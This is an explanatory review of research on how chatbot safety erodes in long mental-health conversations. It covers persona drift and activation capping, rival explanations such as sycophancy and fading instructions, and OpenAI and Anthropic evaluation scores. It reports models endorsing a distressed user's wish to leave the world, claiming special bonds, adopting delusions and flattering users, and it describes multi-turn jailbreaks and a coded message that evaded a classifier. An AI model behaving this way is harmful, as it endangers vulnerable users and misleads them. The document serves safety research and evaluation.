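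Using one model for several roles can bias the results. Weilnhammer and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play the users and rate individual turns, and it was also one of the nine chatbots they tested. When they compared several judges, models rated their own replies 0.9 points less concerning on average than other models did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked safest over whole conversations, which a different model judged, but its turn-by-turn scores may be too favourable. Cheng and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to play the patient and for planning and judging, though they checked the logs for 20 of the patients by hand.

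Matthew Nour, one of the researchers behind the 810 conversations, works for Microsoft AI and owns Microsoft stock. Another, Veith Weilnhammer, is a paid consultant for the company. Microsoft AI also paid for the doctors' ratings. Its Copilot chatbot was not among the nine tested, so the study does not directly compare Copilot with its competitors.

Simulations can also understate the danger. The longest of these conversations had about 100 messages, roughly a sixth of the number Adam Raine and ChatGPT allegedly exchanged in one day near the end of his life. None continued over several weeks or carried notes from one chat to the next. A simulated user doesn't lose sleep or stop confiding in family, so these experiments can't measure how growing dependence on the chatbot changes the effect of its replies.

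### What real conversations show

In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) examined 20,000 real conversations with Ash, a mental health support chatbot from the company Slingshot AI. They randomly sampled 10,000 conversations from September 2025 and 10,000 from December, all from users who had agreed to share their data for research. Ash's conversational model can give users crisis contacts, and a separate classifier that reads their messages can display a banner with similar information.

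A language model screened each conversation four times for signs of suicide risk or self-injury and flagged 800 conversations. Ash's classifier had already detected 456 of them. Clinicians reviewed the 344 it had not detected and confirmed a risk in 80. In 77 of those, Ash's conversational model had provided crisis resources. The other three involved self-injury.

Stamatis and colleagues report this as a failure rate of 0.38%, or three in 800. But the 800 include 264 conversations in which the clinicians found no risk. Without those, the rate is at least 0.56%. That is still low, and much lower than the rates with simulated users, but it measures something narrower, because a conversation counted as a success if Ash or the banner provided crisis resources, whatever else Ash wrote. If Ash had given a helpline number and later promised the user that nothing could go wrong, it would have passed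 this audit but failed Cheng and colleagues' test.

The screening model might also have missed some dangerous conversations. To check, clinicians who did not know its results reviewed 600 conversations chosen at random. They found signs of suicide risk or self-injury in six, and Ash had provided crisis resources in each. From this, Stamatis and colleagues calculate with 95% confidence that undetected failures affect no more than about 0.5% of all conversations.

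For people at risk, the failure rate in conversations like theirs matters more. By the same statistical standard, six successes out of six are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 39%. Estimating the rate well would require clinicians to read many thousands of randomly chosen conversations, because only about one in a hundred contained these signs.

The real conversations also contained language that a simulation might not have produced. One user invented a code in which symbols stood for self-harm and colours for levels of risk. Later messages that used only the code did not trigger the classifier, which checked each message separately, because nothing in them explicitly mentioned self-harm or suicide. The conversational model had the user's earlier explanation of the code and responded with crisis resources.

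Real conversation logs also have gaps. Users who agree to share their data may be more trusting or less distressed than those who refuse. Logs don't show what happened to people after the chat, or dangers they never expressed. The screening also covered only suicide and self-injury, so it could have missed a chatbot agreeing for three weeks with a delusion like Allan Brooks's.

The authors' ties to the product are another reason for caution. Four of the six work for Slingshot AI, and a fifth received research funding from it. They did disclose the three failures and count them as failures, but they also described circumstances that made each one look less serious. Outsiders can't check the authors' reading of the conversations because the transcripts are private.

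The audit can't show whether Ash's failure rate rises during a conversation, because Stamatis and colleagues judged each conversation as a whole and included some with as few as three messages. They also ran a separate test that compared first and second replies, using fixed questions about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs, each followed by the same message. Without its classifier, Ash gave harmful content in 6.2% of first replies and 12.3% of second replies. The rate tripled for one competitor, Kimi K2, from 25.1% to 75.7%, but fell slightly for GPT-5.2, from 42.7% to 39.3%. Because the researchers chose the follow-up message to test the safeguards, these changes reflect that message's content as well as its position in the conversation.

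Slingshot AI could use the transcripts it already has to check whether safeguards weaken as conversations get longer. It would need to find similar disclosures at different points in long conversations, have clinicians grade the replies without knowing where each one appeared, and compare the failure rates.

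## Why a model's behaviour shifts: the Assistant Axis study and rival explanations

Comparing failure rates early and late in a conversation can show that a chatbot's safeguards weaken, but it can't show why. Chatting with a model doesn't alter its parameters, so the cause must lie in how the model processes a growing transcript. One possibility is persona drift, a model's gradual move away from the assistant character its developer trained it to play. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured this drift inside three models and found a way to limit it. Some of the team work at Anthropic, which also ran one of the two fellowship programmes behind the research.

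### Finding the assistant among 275 roles

Before a developer turns a language model into an assistant, the model learns to continue all kinds of text, including dialogue by pirates, poets and doctors. Later training teaches it to write as one character, the helpful assistant. Lu and colleagues studied how a model represents that character and how reliably the model keeps to it.

The Assistant Axis study examined activations, the lists of numbers that each layer of a model computes for every token. Researchers can treat each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, where a direction may correspond to a trait such as calmness.

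The three models, which anyone can download, were Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers had each one play 275 roles, from consultant and reviewer to ghost and leviathan. Five instructions for each role, combined with 240 questions, produced 1,200 replies per role. A separate model judged whether each reply was in character. The researchers averaged the activations over the replies that passed to get a typical point for each role, and did the same for 1,200 replies in which the model answered as itself.

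The Assistant Axis is the difference between two averages:

axis = (mean activation of the default assistant) − (mean activation of the fully played roles).

Projecting a reply's activations onto the axis gives a single number, which is high when the model is writing much as it does in its default character and low when it is closer to the other roles.

Any two averages differ in some direction, so the researchers needed evidence that this one, the Assistant Axis, matters. They also looked for the direction along which the roles varied most, without using the assistant's replies. In all three models, characters unlike an assistant, such as bards, tricksters and ghosts, lay at one end, and analysts, reviewers and other professionals lay at the other. The default assistant was almost at the professional end. The direction of greatest variation closely resembled the Assistant Axis, with a similarity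 above 0.71 in each model's middle layer, where 1 means identical.

Lu and colleagues then changed the activations directly. Pushing a model away from the assistant end made it more likely to adopt another identity. When told to act as a debugger, Qwen normally gave its own name and said it was a language model. After the push, it called itself Alex Carter and claimed more than a decade of experience. Pushing models towards the assistant end made them less likely to give harmful replies when a prompt assigned them a malicious persona. Position on the axis therefore influences behaviour.

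Part of the axis seems to exist before assistant training. When the researchers applied it to models without that training, the models more often described themselves as therapists, consultants and other helpful people. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) discusses the related argument that developers never fully define the assistant and the model fills the gaps with patterns from its training text. If so, the model could shift into many similar characters.

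### What moves a model along the axis

Lu and colleagues had three other models play users who wanted coding help, writing help, emotional support, or a philosophical discussion about AI. They ran 100 conversations on each subject for each pairing of tested model and simulated user. Each conversation had up to 15 exchanges (30 messages).

The models stayed close to the assistant end when they helped with code and writing, but drifted well away from it in the therapy-like conversations and the discussions about AI. Their replies tended to be far from the assistant end when users disclosed emotional vulnerability or pressed the model to reflect on its own nature or describe what it experiences. Technical questions, requests for practical advice and tasks with a clear end point kept the models close to that end.

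Much longer coding sessions may be less stable. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models at 12 points in a real coding session and found that persona drift was common but varied greatly between models, with average gaps ranging from −0.15 to 0.83 points on a scale from 0 to 3. One session had 1,242 turns, far more than the 15 exchanges in the Assistant Axis experiment. The scale measures whether a model still sounds like an assistant, so a drop doesn't necessarily mean its replies are unsafe.

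In the shorter conversations, the content of the user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. This suggests that a model's position mostly depends on what the user has just written, rather than shifting a little further with every message. On this account, a conversation about distress drifts because the user's messages keep prompting the model to respond as something other than an assistant. But a late message also reflects everything written before it, so the analysis can't fully separate the effect of the message from the effect of the history.

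If the latest message matters most, changing the subject should return the model to its usual behaviour, and in one case it partly did. Lu and colleagues told Qwen to play a broker of illegal financial information, and it answered a series of unethical questions. After several ordinary requests for explanations, its position on the Assistant Axis returned to the normal range for an assistant, and it refused the next harmful question in half of the repeated trials.

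To measure how distance from the assistant end relates to harm, the researchers combined the 275 roles with ten harmless questions to create 2,750 opening exchanges, then followed each with 440 harmful questions, one at a time. Models near the assistant end very rarely gave harmful replies. The further the opening reply was from that end, the more often the next reply was harmful, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. Position therefore explains only about 15% to 27% of the variation in harmful replies, and leaving the assistant end doesn't always lead to harm. For example, an angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant, but models playing the demon gave more harmful replies.

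That experiment used two exchanges and an explicit instruction to play a role. The evidence that gradual drift leads to harm in longer conversations comes from a few cases. In one, a simulated user in distress became attached to Llama. The model was cautious at first but later claimed a special bond with the user, and its position on the axis slowly fell. Near the end, the user wanted to talk only to Llama and then wrote about leaving the world behind. Llama endorsed the idea instead of treating it as an emergency.

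### Activation capping

Lu and colleagues tried to prevent such replies with activation capping, which stops a model's position on the axis from falling below a set level. At each chosen layer, they replace the activation h with

h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0).

Here v is the axis, scaled to length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the position of the activation h along it, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If τ is 5 and the position is 8, the minimum of 8 − 5 and 0 is 0, so nothing changes. If the position is 3, the minimum is −2, so the formula adds 2v, which raises the position to 5. The rest of the activation stays the same, so the model can still use what it has computed about the subject and the user.

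The researchers set τ at the 25th percentile of the positions in their recorded replies, which was close to the assistant's average. They capped eight of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. Capping reduced the rate of harmful replies by nearly 60% on 1,100 prompts that assigned a malicious persona and asked for something harmful. The models lost no measurable ability on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence, and some settings slightly improved their scores.

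Without capping, these prompts succeeded between 65% and 88% of the time across the three models, so a 60% reduction would still leave roughly 26% to 35% succeeding. The researchers also used the same tests to choose the best of many settings, which probably inflates the result a little. None of the four ability tests covers fiction or role-play, where users may want the model to leave its usual character.

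With capping, Llama gently suggested that the distressed user connect with other people, and later identified the user's suicidal messages as signs of serious distress. Lu and colleagues replayed the user's original messages, so the simulated user couldn't respond to the better replies. They don't claim that the new replies were the best possible, and a few replayed cases can't show how often capping would help over hundreds of messages.

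The three models are also much smaller than the leading commercial ones, and none of them reasoned at length before answering. Nearly all the conversations used simulated users. Capping requires access to a model's internals, so with a closed model, only the developer could apply it.

### What each rival explanation predicts

The axis shows where a model has moved, but several causes could have moved it there. Each would call for a different way of restoring safe behaviour.

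| Explanation | Would a fresh chat help? | Would repeating safety instructions help? | More specific test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training mostly on short exchanges | Yes | Unclear | Train the model on long conversations |
| Consistency with the model's earlier replies | Yes | Only if the instructions outweigh those replies | Replace the earlier replies |
| Sycophancy | Until the user repeats the view or a memory feature supplies it | If they tell the model to disagree when necessary | Change what the user wants to hear |
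| Early instructions losing influence | Yes | Yes | Add harmless text of the same length |
| The user's framing becoming the norm | Unless the user or a memory feature brings the framing back | If they challenge the framing | Remove the framing but keep the length |

All five explanations predict that starting a fresh chat will usually help, so an improvement afterwards can't identify the cause. Replacing part of the transcript can reveal more. The causes may also work together, since a model that gives a sycophantic reply may then match it in later replies.

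### The same message in a new chat and an old one

Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026), in *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, came close to directly testing the fresh chat. One researcher played Lee, a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation, in a 116-message conversation with an earlier version of GPT-5. The researchers then prefilled five other models with none of that conversation, its first 50 messages, or all 116, and sent the same 12 test messages each time. Human raters scored the replies for risk and safety on scales from 0 to 3.

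GPT-4o's average risk score rose from 0.77 with no history to 1.50 after 50 messages and 2.12 after 116. Its safety score fell from 0.71 to 0.15. It denied being conscious with no history but claimed to be "an emergent mind" with the full history. Gemini 3 Pro also became riskier. Grok 4.1 Fast already scored 1.65 for risk with no history, so starting a fresh chat would have offered little protection.

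Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant became safer as the conversation history grew. The safer models often acknowledged earlier mistakes and used the established relationship to encourage the user to seek help. For these models, a fresh chat could make replies less protective by removing evidence that the user was unwell.

Anyone who explains decline as an unavoidable effect of long transcripts has to account for these two models. The delusion became more extreme as the history grew, so the experiment doesn't identify what made the other models worse. Nicholls and colleagues also collected only one reply for each combination of model, message and history. The raters didn't know which model had written a reply, but they knew how much history the model had received.

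In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) used real transcripts from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots. Allan Brooks helped the team find participants. The researchers took short stretches of conversation, usually about 20 messages, and had newer models reply to the user's messages. For GPT-5.4, they also tested the effect of restoring more of the earlier conversation.

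When users expressed suicidal thoughts, GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0% of replies. The failure rate was 41.1% when the model's context included 350 more of the earlier messages. Only long conversations had that many extra messages, so differences between conversations may explain part of the rise. The self-harm tests also drew on only six participants.

Moore and colleagues tried to separate the length of the history from what the chatbot had already done in it. They fitted the model

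y = α + β₁(N/100) + β₂(p/0.1) + ε,

where y records whether a reply showed a given behaviour, N is the number of added messages and p is the share of earlier replies that showed the same behaviour. The constant α is the baseline, and ε is the remaining error. β₁ estimates the effect of another 100 messages when p stays the same.

With p held constant, another 100 messages raised delusional behaviour by about four percentage points and claims of affection or special connection by about six, and reduced attempts to discourage harm by about four. Consistency with earlier replies of the same kind therefore can't explain the whole change. But β₁ doesn't isolate the effect of length, because the added messages also contain the user's beliefs, the tone of the relationship and other kinds of replies from the chatbot.

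### Matching its own earlier replies

A language model continues the text it is given, so it may follow the example of an earlier harmful reply. Researchers could test this explanation by changing the harmful replies while keeping the user's messages the same. In a similar test, Weilnhammer and colleagues replaced one concerning reply and found that later ones improved, though their simulated user could also react to the change.

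*History Anchors* (Rodríguez Salgado, 2026) tested consistency in short decision tasks. Each of 17 models received a record of three harmful actions, such as buying leaked exam papers and studying from them, then chose one of four next steps, two safe and two unsafe. Six models, including Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, never chose an unsafe step. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose one in 76% of the tasks, and in 47% when Rodríguez Salgado reordered the options.

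A record of unsafe actions alone never led six of the models to choose an unsafe step. When the system prompt also told them to stay consistent with the earlier actions, the four more capable ones, Opus, Sonnet, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, chose an unsafe step in 91% to 98% of the tasks. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini did so in only 14% and 22%. With the same instruction and a record of safe actions, no model chose an unsafe step in more than 8% of the tasks. A user's plea not to change might have a similar effect in a long emotional conversation, although these tasks didn't include conversations with a distressed person.

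Other experiments show that a model's earlier replies affect more than safety. Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) found in *Old Habits Die Hard* that behaviours such as making up facts tend to persist from one reply to the next, and that this persistence correlates with similarity between the model's successive internal states. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) found in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* that errors and habits of style also carry over from earlier replies. Response quality often held up when they replaced all the model's earlier replies with one-sentence summaries.

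That finding suggests a remedy less drastic than starting a new chat. A system could keep everything the user wrote, including any disclosure of suicidal thoughts, and shorten or remove the chatbot's own replies. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) describes an experiment that replays a user's messages, replaces every earlier reply with the word "Acknowledged", and has the same model write the final reply again. The experiment measures success at tasks, but researchers could test the remedy by using the same method on conversations like Lee's and grading the final reply for safety.

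### Instructions that lose influence

A mechanism called attention determines how much each earlier token contributes to a model's next one. If the model spread its attention evenly, instructions of m tokens would receive m/t of it in a transcript of t tokens. A system prompt of 1,000 tokens would get half the attention in a transcript of 2,000 tokens, but 1% in one of 100,000.

*A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) derives this 1/t decline and reports an experiment that supports it as a cause of fading instructions. But real models don't spread attention evenly, and according to the paper, attention is a poor guide to how much information a model uses. Some tokens attract a lot of attention but carry little of the prompt's content.

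Drift can begin well before a transcript reaches 100,000 tokens. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Li and others in which models strayed significantly from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation. In *Drift No More?* (2025), models also drifted from their goals, but the drift levelled off, and reminders of the goal reduced it. *ContextEcho* describes an intervention that restored the assistant's usual manner in long coding sessions without a restart. These results support the idea behind Anthropic's mid-conversation reminders, but they measure how well models keep to a goal or a manner of writing. There appears to be no published test of whether repeating instructions restores safe replies to someone in distress after hundreds of messages.

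Fading instructions can't explain all of the decline. Lu and colleagues used no system prompt in the conversations that drifted, and Nicholls and colleagues used no custom one. OpenAI's August 2025 statement also concerned safety training, which isn't part of the transcript. If developer instructions just lost their influence, the model should move back towards the behaviour it learned in training.

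*Persistent Personas?* (2025) found that models told to play a persona were at first more likely than ordinary models to answer unsafe requests. As the conversations continued, they refused more of those requests and behaved more like ordinary models. In conversations that focused on the persona, they also refused harmless requests more often. A model can therefore become safer as an instruction fades, if that instruction had made it less safe.

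Early facts don't always lose their influence, either. *DailySafe* (2026) describes 60 pairs of conversations that differed in one earlier user message. In one pair, a user wants to enter a garage with a clearance of 2.10 metres, having said earlier that the vehicle is 2.26 metres tall in one version and 2.00 metres in the other. GPT-6 Sol supported the user's plan in 17.2% of trials when the earlier message made it dangerous and in 85.0% when it didn't. For Claude Opus 5.5, the figures were 3.3% and 73.3%. The final request and the model's earlier replies were the same in both versions, so the models must have used the earlier fact. Everyday hazards like this are easier to state in a single message than a gradual decline in someone's mental health.

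### Agreement and the user's framing

Sycophancy can explain why a model accepts a harmful belief, but it explains a rising failure rate only if the model becomes more agreeable as the conversation goes on. Jain and Park (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested this with two weeks of real conversations from 38 people. Models generally agreed more when they had some of this context. The largest increases came from memory profiles, which summarise what a system has learned about a user. These profiles raised agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Starting a new chat may therefore not remove the problem if the chatbot's memory feature is still on.

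Some models became more sycophantic even when the added context was synthetic and unrelated to the user. This suggests that extra text alone can increase sycophancy, whatever the user believes.

*Why LLMs Give In* (2026) reports that when users offered no evidence, models gave in to them on medical questions in 1.99% of single-turn trials and 8.69% of multi-turn trials. The higher multi-turn rate could reflect more chances to give in, since four or five independent chances at 1.99% each would produce a similar total. False sources made models more likely to give in during single-turn trials but less likely in multi-turn ones, so a user's persistence and evidence seem to work differently.

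Praise and flattery are also a poor explanation for the decline in the delusion experiments. In the regression by Moore and colleagues, more context had no clear effect on sycophantic behaviour, although delusional replies increased. Nicholls and colleagues found that praise didn't rise and fall consistently with risk. In their experiment, GPT-4o was only mildly flattering, yet it accepted more of Lee's delusion as the conversation history grew.

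A model can adopt a user's assumptions without praising them. After 50 messages, GPT-4o was using Lee's terms "glitches" and "layers of reality" as if they described real things. Once the model has adopted those assumptions, helping Lee investigate a glitch may seem helpful, while questioning his beliefs breaks with the rest of the conversation.

*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) provides the best evidence that framing can influence a model without a persuasive user. Grok 4's stated views on political issues shifted by 27.2% after it read texts from the opposing side. GPT-5's stated beliefs shifted by 54.7% after ten rounds of discussion about moral dilemmas and safety. Grok made no concessions while reading, so a tendency to stay consistent with its own earlier replies can't explain its shift. However, changes in political views may not carry over to crisis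 responses.

In real conversations, the user's framing and the model's replies strengthen each other. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) analysed the chats of 19 people who had experienced severe delusional episodes and found a pattern consistent with this feedback. The researchers couldn't ethically induce delusions to test cause and effect. An experiment could separate the two influences by rewriting either Lee's messages or the chatbot's replies in his transcript in neutral terms, keeping the length the same.

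### Training on short exchanges

Salmani and Lewis point out that most safety training rewards good answers to short examples with a single harmful request. A model trained this way gets little practice at recovering from its own mistakes or questioning an assumption it has accepted for 100 messages. This explanation is compatible with all the others, because it concerns why training didn't prepare the model to resist the effects they describe.

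This explanation predicts that training on longer conversations should help. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) tested this by expanding single requests into conversations of up to ten turns and using them to train small models that process both text and images. The trained models became much safer in multi-turn tests, kept their strong single-turn performance and went longer before failing. In one example, the original model refused a harmful request in a single message but helped when the user spread it over four turns, while the retrained model still withheld the harmful details.

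The improvement shows that developers can train models to resist this kind of failure, at least over short conversations. It doesn't prove that the failure came from a lack of such training, since extra training could also compensate for instructions losing their influence or for a model's tendency to match its earlier replies. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 may have become safer in Lee's conversation because their developers trained them on longer exchanges, but the experiment can't show which part of their training made the difference.

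## How OpenAI and Anthropic test long conversations

Before developers can train a model to stay safe in long conversations, they need tests that show when it fails. OpenAI and Anthropic have built such tests and publish some of the scores, mostly in the system cards for new models. Each score depends on which conversations the developer chose and what it counted as a failure. Both companies have revised their tests since 2025.

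### GPT-4o's two self-harm scores

The Raines' lawyers rely on two scores for GPT-4o from the system card OpenAI published with GPT-5 in August 2025. They say GPT-4o scored 100% on one self-harm test and 73.5% on another. They describe the first as single-turn and the second as multi-turn, and attribute the gap to the extra turns.

The tests probably also differed in difficulty. The lower score appears to come from OpenAI's Production Benchmarks, a set of conversations. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says that OpenAI built this set around cases its existing models didn't yet handle well. GPT-4o was probably one of those models.

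Choosing cases this way can produce a large gap even if every test is a single message. Suppose a model always handles 98 of 100 difficult messages correctly and fails half the time on the other two. Its overall score is 99%. If the developer then builds a new test only from messages the model has failed on, every item will resemble those two, and the model will score about 50%.

The gap is less likely to come from the model having more chances to fail in a longer conversation, because OpenAI's standard tests grade only the final reply. If OpenAI scored the 2025 set the same way, the lower score reflects harder content, the influence of the earlier messages, or both. To separate these causes, OpenAI would have to test the same final message with and without the earlier ones.

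Other tests built around failures produced even lower scores. The August 2025 version of GPT-5 scored 27.3% on a new mental health test and 50.7% on one for emotional reliance. After an update on 3 October, the scores were 92.6% and 97.6%, so failures fell by about 90% and 95%. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that failures in real ChatGPT traffic fell by less, 65% and about 80%.

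### The claim of 95% reliability

In the same post, on 27 October 2025, OpenAI estimated that its latest models "maintained over 95% reliability in longer conversations". Two months earlier, it had conceded that long conversations can weaken its safeguards. The estimate came from a new set of long conversations, which OpenAI had based on real-world scenarios and selected because models were likely to fail on them. In the text of the post, OpenAI doesn't define reliability or state how many conversations it used or how long they were.

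In a chart caption in the post, OpenAI writes that the October version of GPT-5 is safer in long conversations where users ask for self-harm instructions, and that its safety "holds up better over long conversations". This implies that the earlier version's safety declined more as conversations grew longer. The caption is perhaps the closest OpenAI has come to publishing evidence of erosion, but it doesn't show whether the October version also became less safe, only more slowly.

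The October model scored 91% on another set of more than 1,000 challenging conversations about self-harm and suicide. Its score on long conversations was higher, more likely because the two sets differ in difficulty or in what they count as a failure than because length makes GPT-5 safer. The plaintiffs' way of reading GPT-4o's two scores would suggest that length does make GPT-5 safer.

Clinicians also disagree about what counts as a good reply. The psychiatrists and psychologists who judged more than 1,800 replies for OpenAI agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. They judged that the new model gave 52% fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o in difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. That comparison is more informative than a score near 100%, because the same experts judged both models' answers to the same kind of conversation.

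### Grading every reply to a simulated user

In a static multi-turn test, the developer fixes the conversation in advance and grades only the last reply, so the test doesn't measure how the model's earlier answers affect its later ones. OpenAI now also runs dynamic tests, in which a simulated user responds to what the model writes and tries to draw out bad replies, so each conversation can take a different course. OpenAI grades every reply and reports the share that complies with its policies.

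OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for ChatGPT's August update, gives these scores for six models. The last column comes from a separate self-harm test that grades only the final reply.

| Model | Mental health, dynamic | Emotional reliance, dynamic | Self-harm, dynamic | Self-harm, final reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 0.984 | 0.987 | 0.816 | 0.846 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 0.996 | 0.965 | 0.839 | 0.844 |
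| GPT-5.5 Instant, May update | 0.981 | 0.988 | 0.852 | 0.875 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | 0.991 | 0.989 | 0.967 | 0.937 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | 0.981 | 0.961 | 0.901 | 0.934 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, August | 0.977 | 0.965 | 0.911 | 0.932 |

The share of unsafe replies in the dynamic self-harm test fell from 18.4% for GPT-5.3 Instant to 3.3% for the June update, then tripled to 9.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Results on the other two dynamic tests also worsened between June and August, but only the self-harm increase was statistically significant for Sol.

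Results on the final-reply test hardly changed over the same period, so OpenAI would have seen no sign of the problem if it had relied on that test alone. The two tests use different conversations, so the subject matter may account for some of the difference in results. Still, the dynamic test more closely resembles real use, because a user reads every reply and reacts to it.

A small difference in the score per reply can become large over a conversation. If failures were independent, the chance that 20 replies were all safe would be about 51% (0.967^20) for the June update and about 12% (0.901^20) for GPT-5.6 Sol.

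Failures probably aren't independent, and OpenAI's averages don't show how they cluster. In 20-reply conversations, a score of 0.967 means an average of 0.66 unsafe replies per conversation. The share of entirely safe conversations could be anywhere from 34%, if no conversation had more than one unsafe reply, to 96.7%, if every reply was unsafe in the conversations that had any. For a score of 0.901, the range is 0% to 90.1%. Because the ranges overlap, the share of entirely safe conversations could have risen in August while the score per reply fell.

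The averages also don't show whether the failure rate rises during a conversation. OpenAI grades every reply, so it should be able to calculate the rate for each turn.

OpenAI tests models against jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into giving harmful help, by giving an automated attacker a fixed number of attempts. The model passes only if it withstands all of them. A similar measure for self-harm would report how many simulated users completed a whole conversation without receiving an unsafe reply.

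These figures are more useful for comparing models on the same test, and none of them predicts how often ordinary users receive unsafe replies. OpenAI built the dynamic tests around difficult cases, too, and warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic. It ran the models at their lowest reasoning settings, which most ChatGPT conversations use, but it runs its disallowed-content tests without ChatGPT's additional safeguards.

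Even those comparisons have limits. OpenAI says the simulations helped it improve its models, so some of the gain between May and June may come from training against the kinds of failure the test measures. If so, the June model could have been weaker against failures the test leaves out. Grading errors also matter more as scores approach 1. If an automatic grader wrongly marked 3% of safe replies as unsafe, a perfect model would score 0.97.

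### Why online results may differ

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol despite its lower self-harm score. During "online experimentation", which normally means giving a new model to some real users before releasing it to everyone, the company saw no increase in undesirable responses about self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance. It promised to keep monitoring the model and to investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results.

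Both results could be accurate. Real users are rarely as persistent as simulated adversarial users, and ChatGPT's other safeguards may block some of the replies that count as failures in testing. A new weakness that appears only under sustained pressure would have little effect on the average user, though it could still harm the few people whose conversations resemble the test.

A large enough online experiment can detect a change in rare conversations. Suppose that 0.5% of replies to people at risk were unsafe before the update and 1.5% afterwards, the same threefold rise as in the simulations. By a standard calculation, OpenAI would need about 1,550 such replies from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, so each model would have to answer about three million messages in total,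 a small number for a service with hundreds of millions of users.

Recognising the unsafe replies is harder. OpenAI acknowledges that these conversations are hard to detect, because software that finds most of the rare cases also flags many harmless ones. More data won't help if the software misses replies that look dangerous only in the context of a long conversation. A short experiment would also miss harm that takes months to develop. OpenAI doesn't give failure rates for the online experiment or say how long it lasted, so the experiment's result is weaker public evidence than the published test scores.

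Small changes in the true rate of unsafe replies matter because so many people are exposed. OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With the 700 million weekly users it claimed in August 2025, that would be more than a million people a week. If 1% of them received an unsafe reply, more than 10,000 people would be affected.

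### OpenAI's scores after August 2026

The next major model, GPT-6 Astra, did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all three dynamic tests, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September. But GPT-5.6 Sol had done worse than the June update of GPT-5.5, so this improvement alone doesn't establish that Astra matches that update. On 22 September OpenAI added results for two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. They performed about as well as their GPT-5.6 counterparts, with no statistically significant differences.

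OpenAI also tested Astra on conversations about self-harm and violence in which the danger is typically not clear from any single message but can be clear from the whole conversation. Classifiers that judge each message separately work worst on conversations like these. OpenAI reports significant gains on all of these tests. It ran them with and without a safeguard that combines warning signs from different conversations, so any improvement with the safeguard on may come partly from the extra information rather than from a better model.

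OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as much more resistant to jailbreaks, including over longer interactions. This is evidence that training can make a model resist a persistent attacker, but it is weaker evidence that safeguards will hold in conversations with people in distress, who may never ask for anything forbidden.

### Anthropic's single-turn, multi-turn and prefilled tests

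In December 2025, Anthropic published Claude's scores on three kinds of tests involving conversations about suicide and self-harm. It ran the tests without Claude's system prompt to measure how the model behaves without those instructions.

| Model | Single messages with clear risk | Multi-turn scenarios | Prefilled conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 97.2% | 56% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.7% | 78% | 73% |
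| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.6% | 86% | 91% |

For the prefilled test, Anthropic used real conversations in which users expressed mental health struggles or thoughts of suicide or self-harm. Users had shared these conversations through the feedback button. Older Claude models had written the replies and had sometimes handled the conversations badly. Anthropic had a newer model continue each conversation.

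The prefilled score measures how well the newer model recovers, not how likely it is to get into such a conversation itself. A model might rarely make the first mistake but be unable to correct it, or make more mistakes and correct them quickly. For someone deep in a long conversation, recovery can matter more. It also matters after an upgrade, because a user who returns to an old chat may give the new model a transcript full of the old model's replies.

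The three tests use different criteria, so subtracting one column from another doesn't give the effect of conversation length. Opus 4.5 did better on the prefilled conversations than on the multi-turn ones, although Anthropic considers prefilling the harder test. Perhaps a capable model can easily recognize and correct a plainly bad reply earlier in the transcript.

Comparisons within a column are more reliable. Between Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, inappropriate responses fell from 44% to 14% in the multi-turn test and from 64% to 9% in the prefilled one. The single-message failure rate only halved, from 2.8% to 1.4%. Most of the improvement was therefore in situations that a single-turn test doesn't cover.

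### Weak recovery from sycophancy

Opus 4.5 was far worse at recovering from sycophancy. When Anthropic prefilled conversations in which older models might have been telling users what they wanted to hear, Opus 4.5 corrected course appropriately only 10% of the time, compared with 16.5% for Sonnet 4.5 and 37% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

The 10% isn't directly comparable with the 91% for self-harm, because Anthropic ran the sycophancy test on a broad set of older conversations without selecting the ones that had gone wrong. Some may have contained little to correct. Anthropic still accepts that the results show significant room for improvement in all three models.

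Anthropic attributes the pattern to a trade-off between warmth and disagreement. It had trained Haiku 4.5 to push back more, which testers sometimes found excessive, and reduced that tendency in Opus 4.5. If this explanation is right, making a model more pleasant in ordinary conversations can make it less able to reverse its position in the few where it should, such as after weeks of agreeing with someone in Allan Brooks's position.

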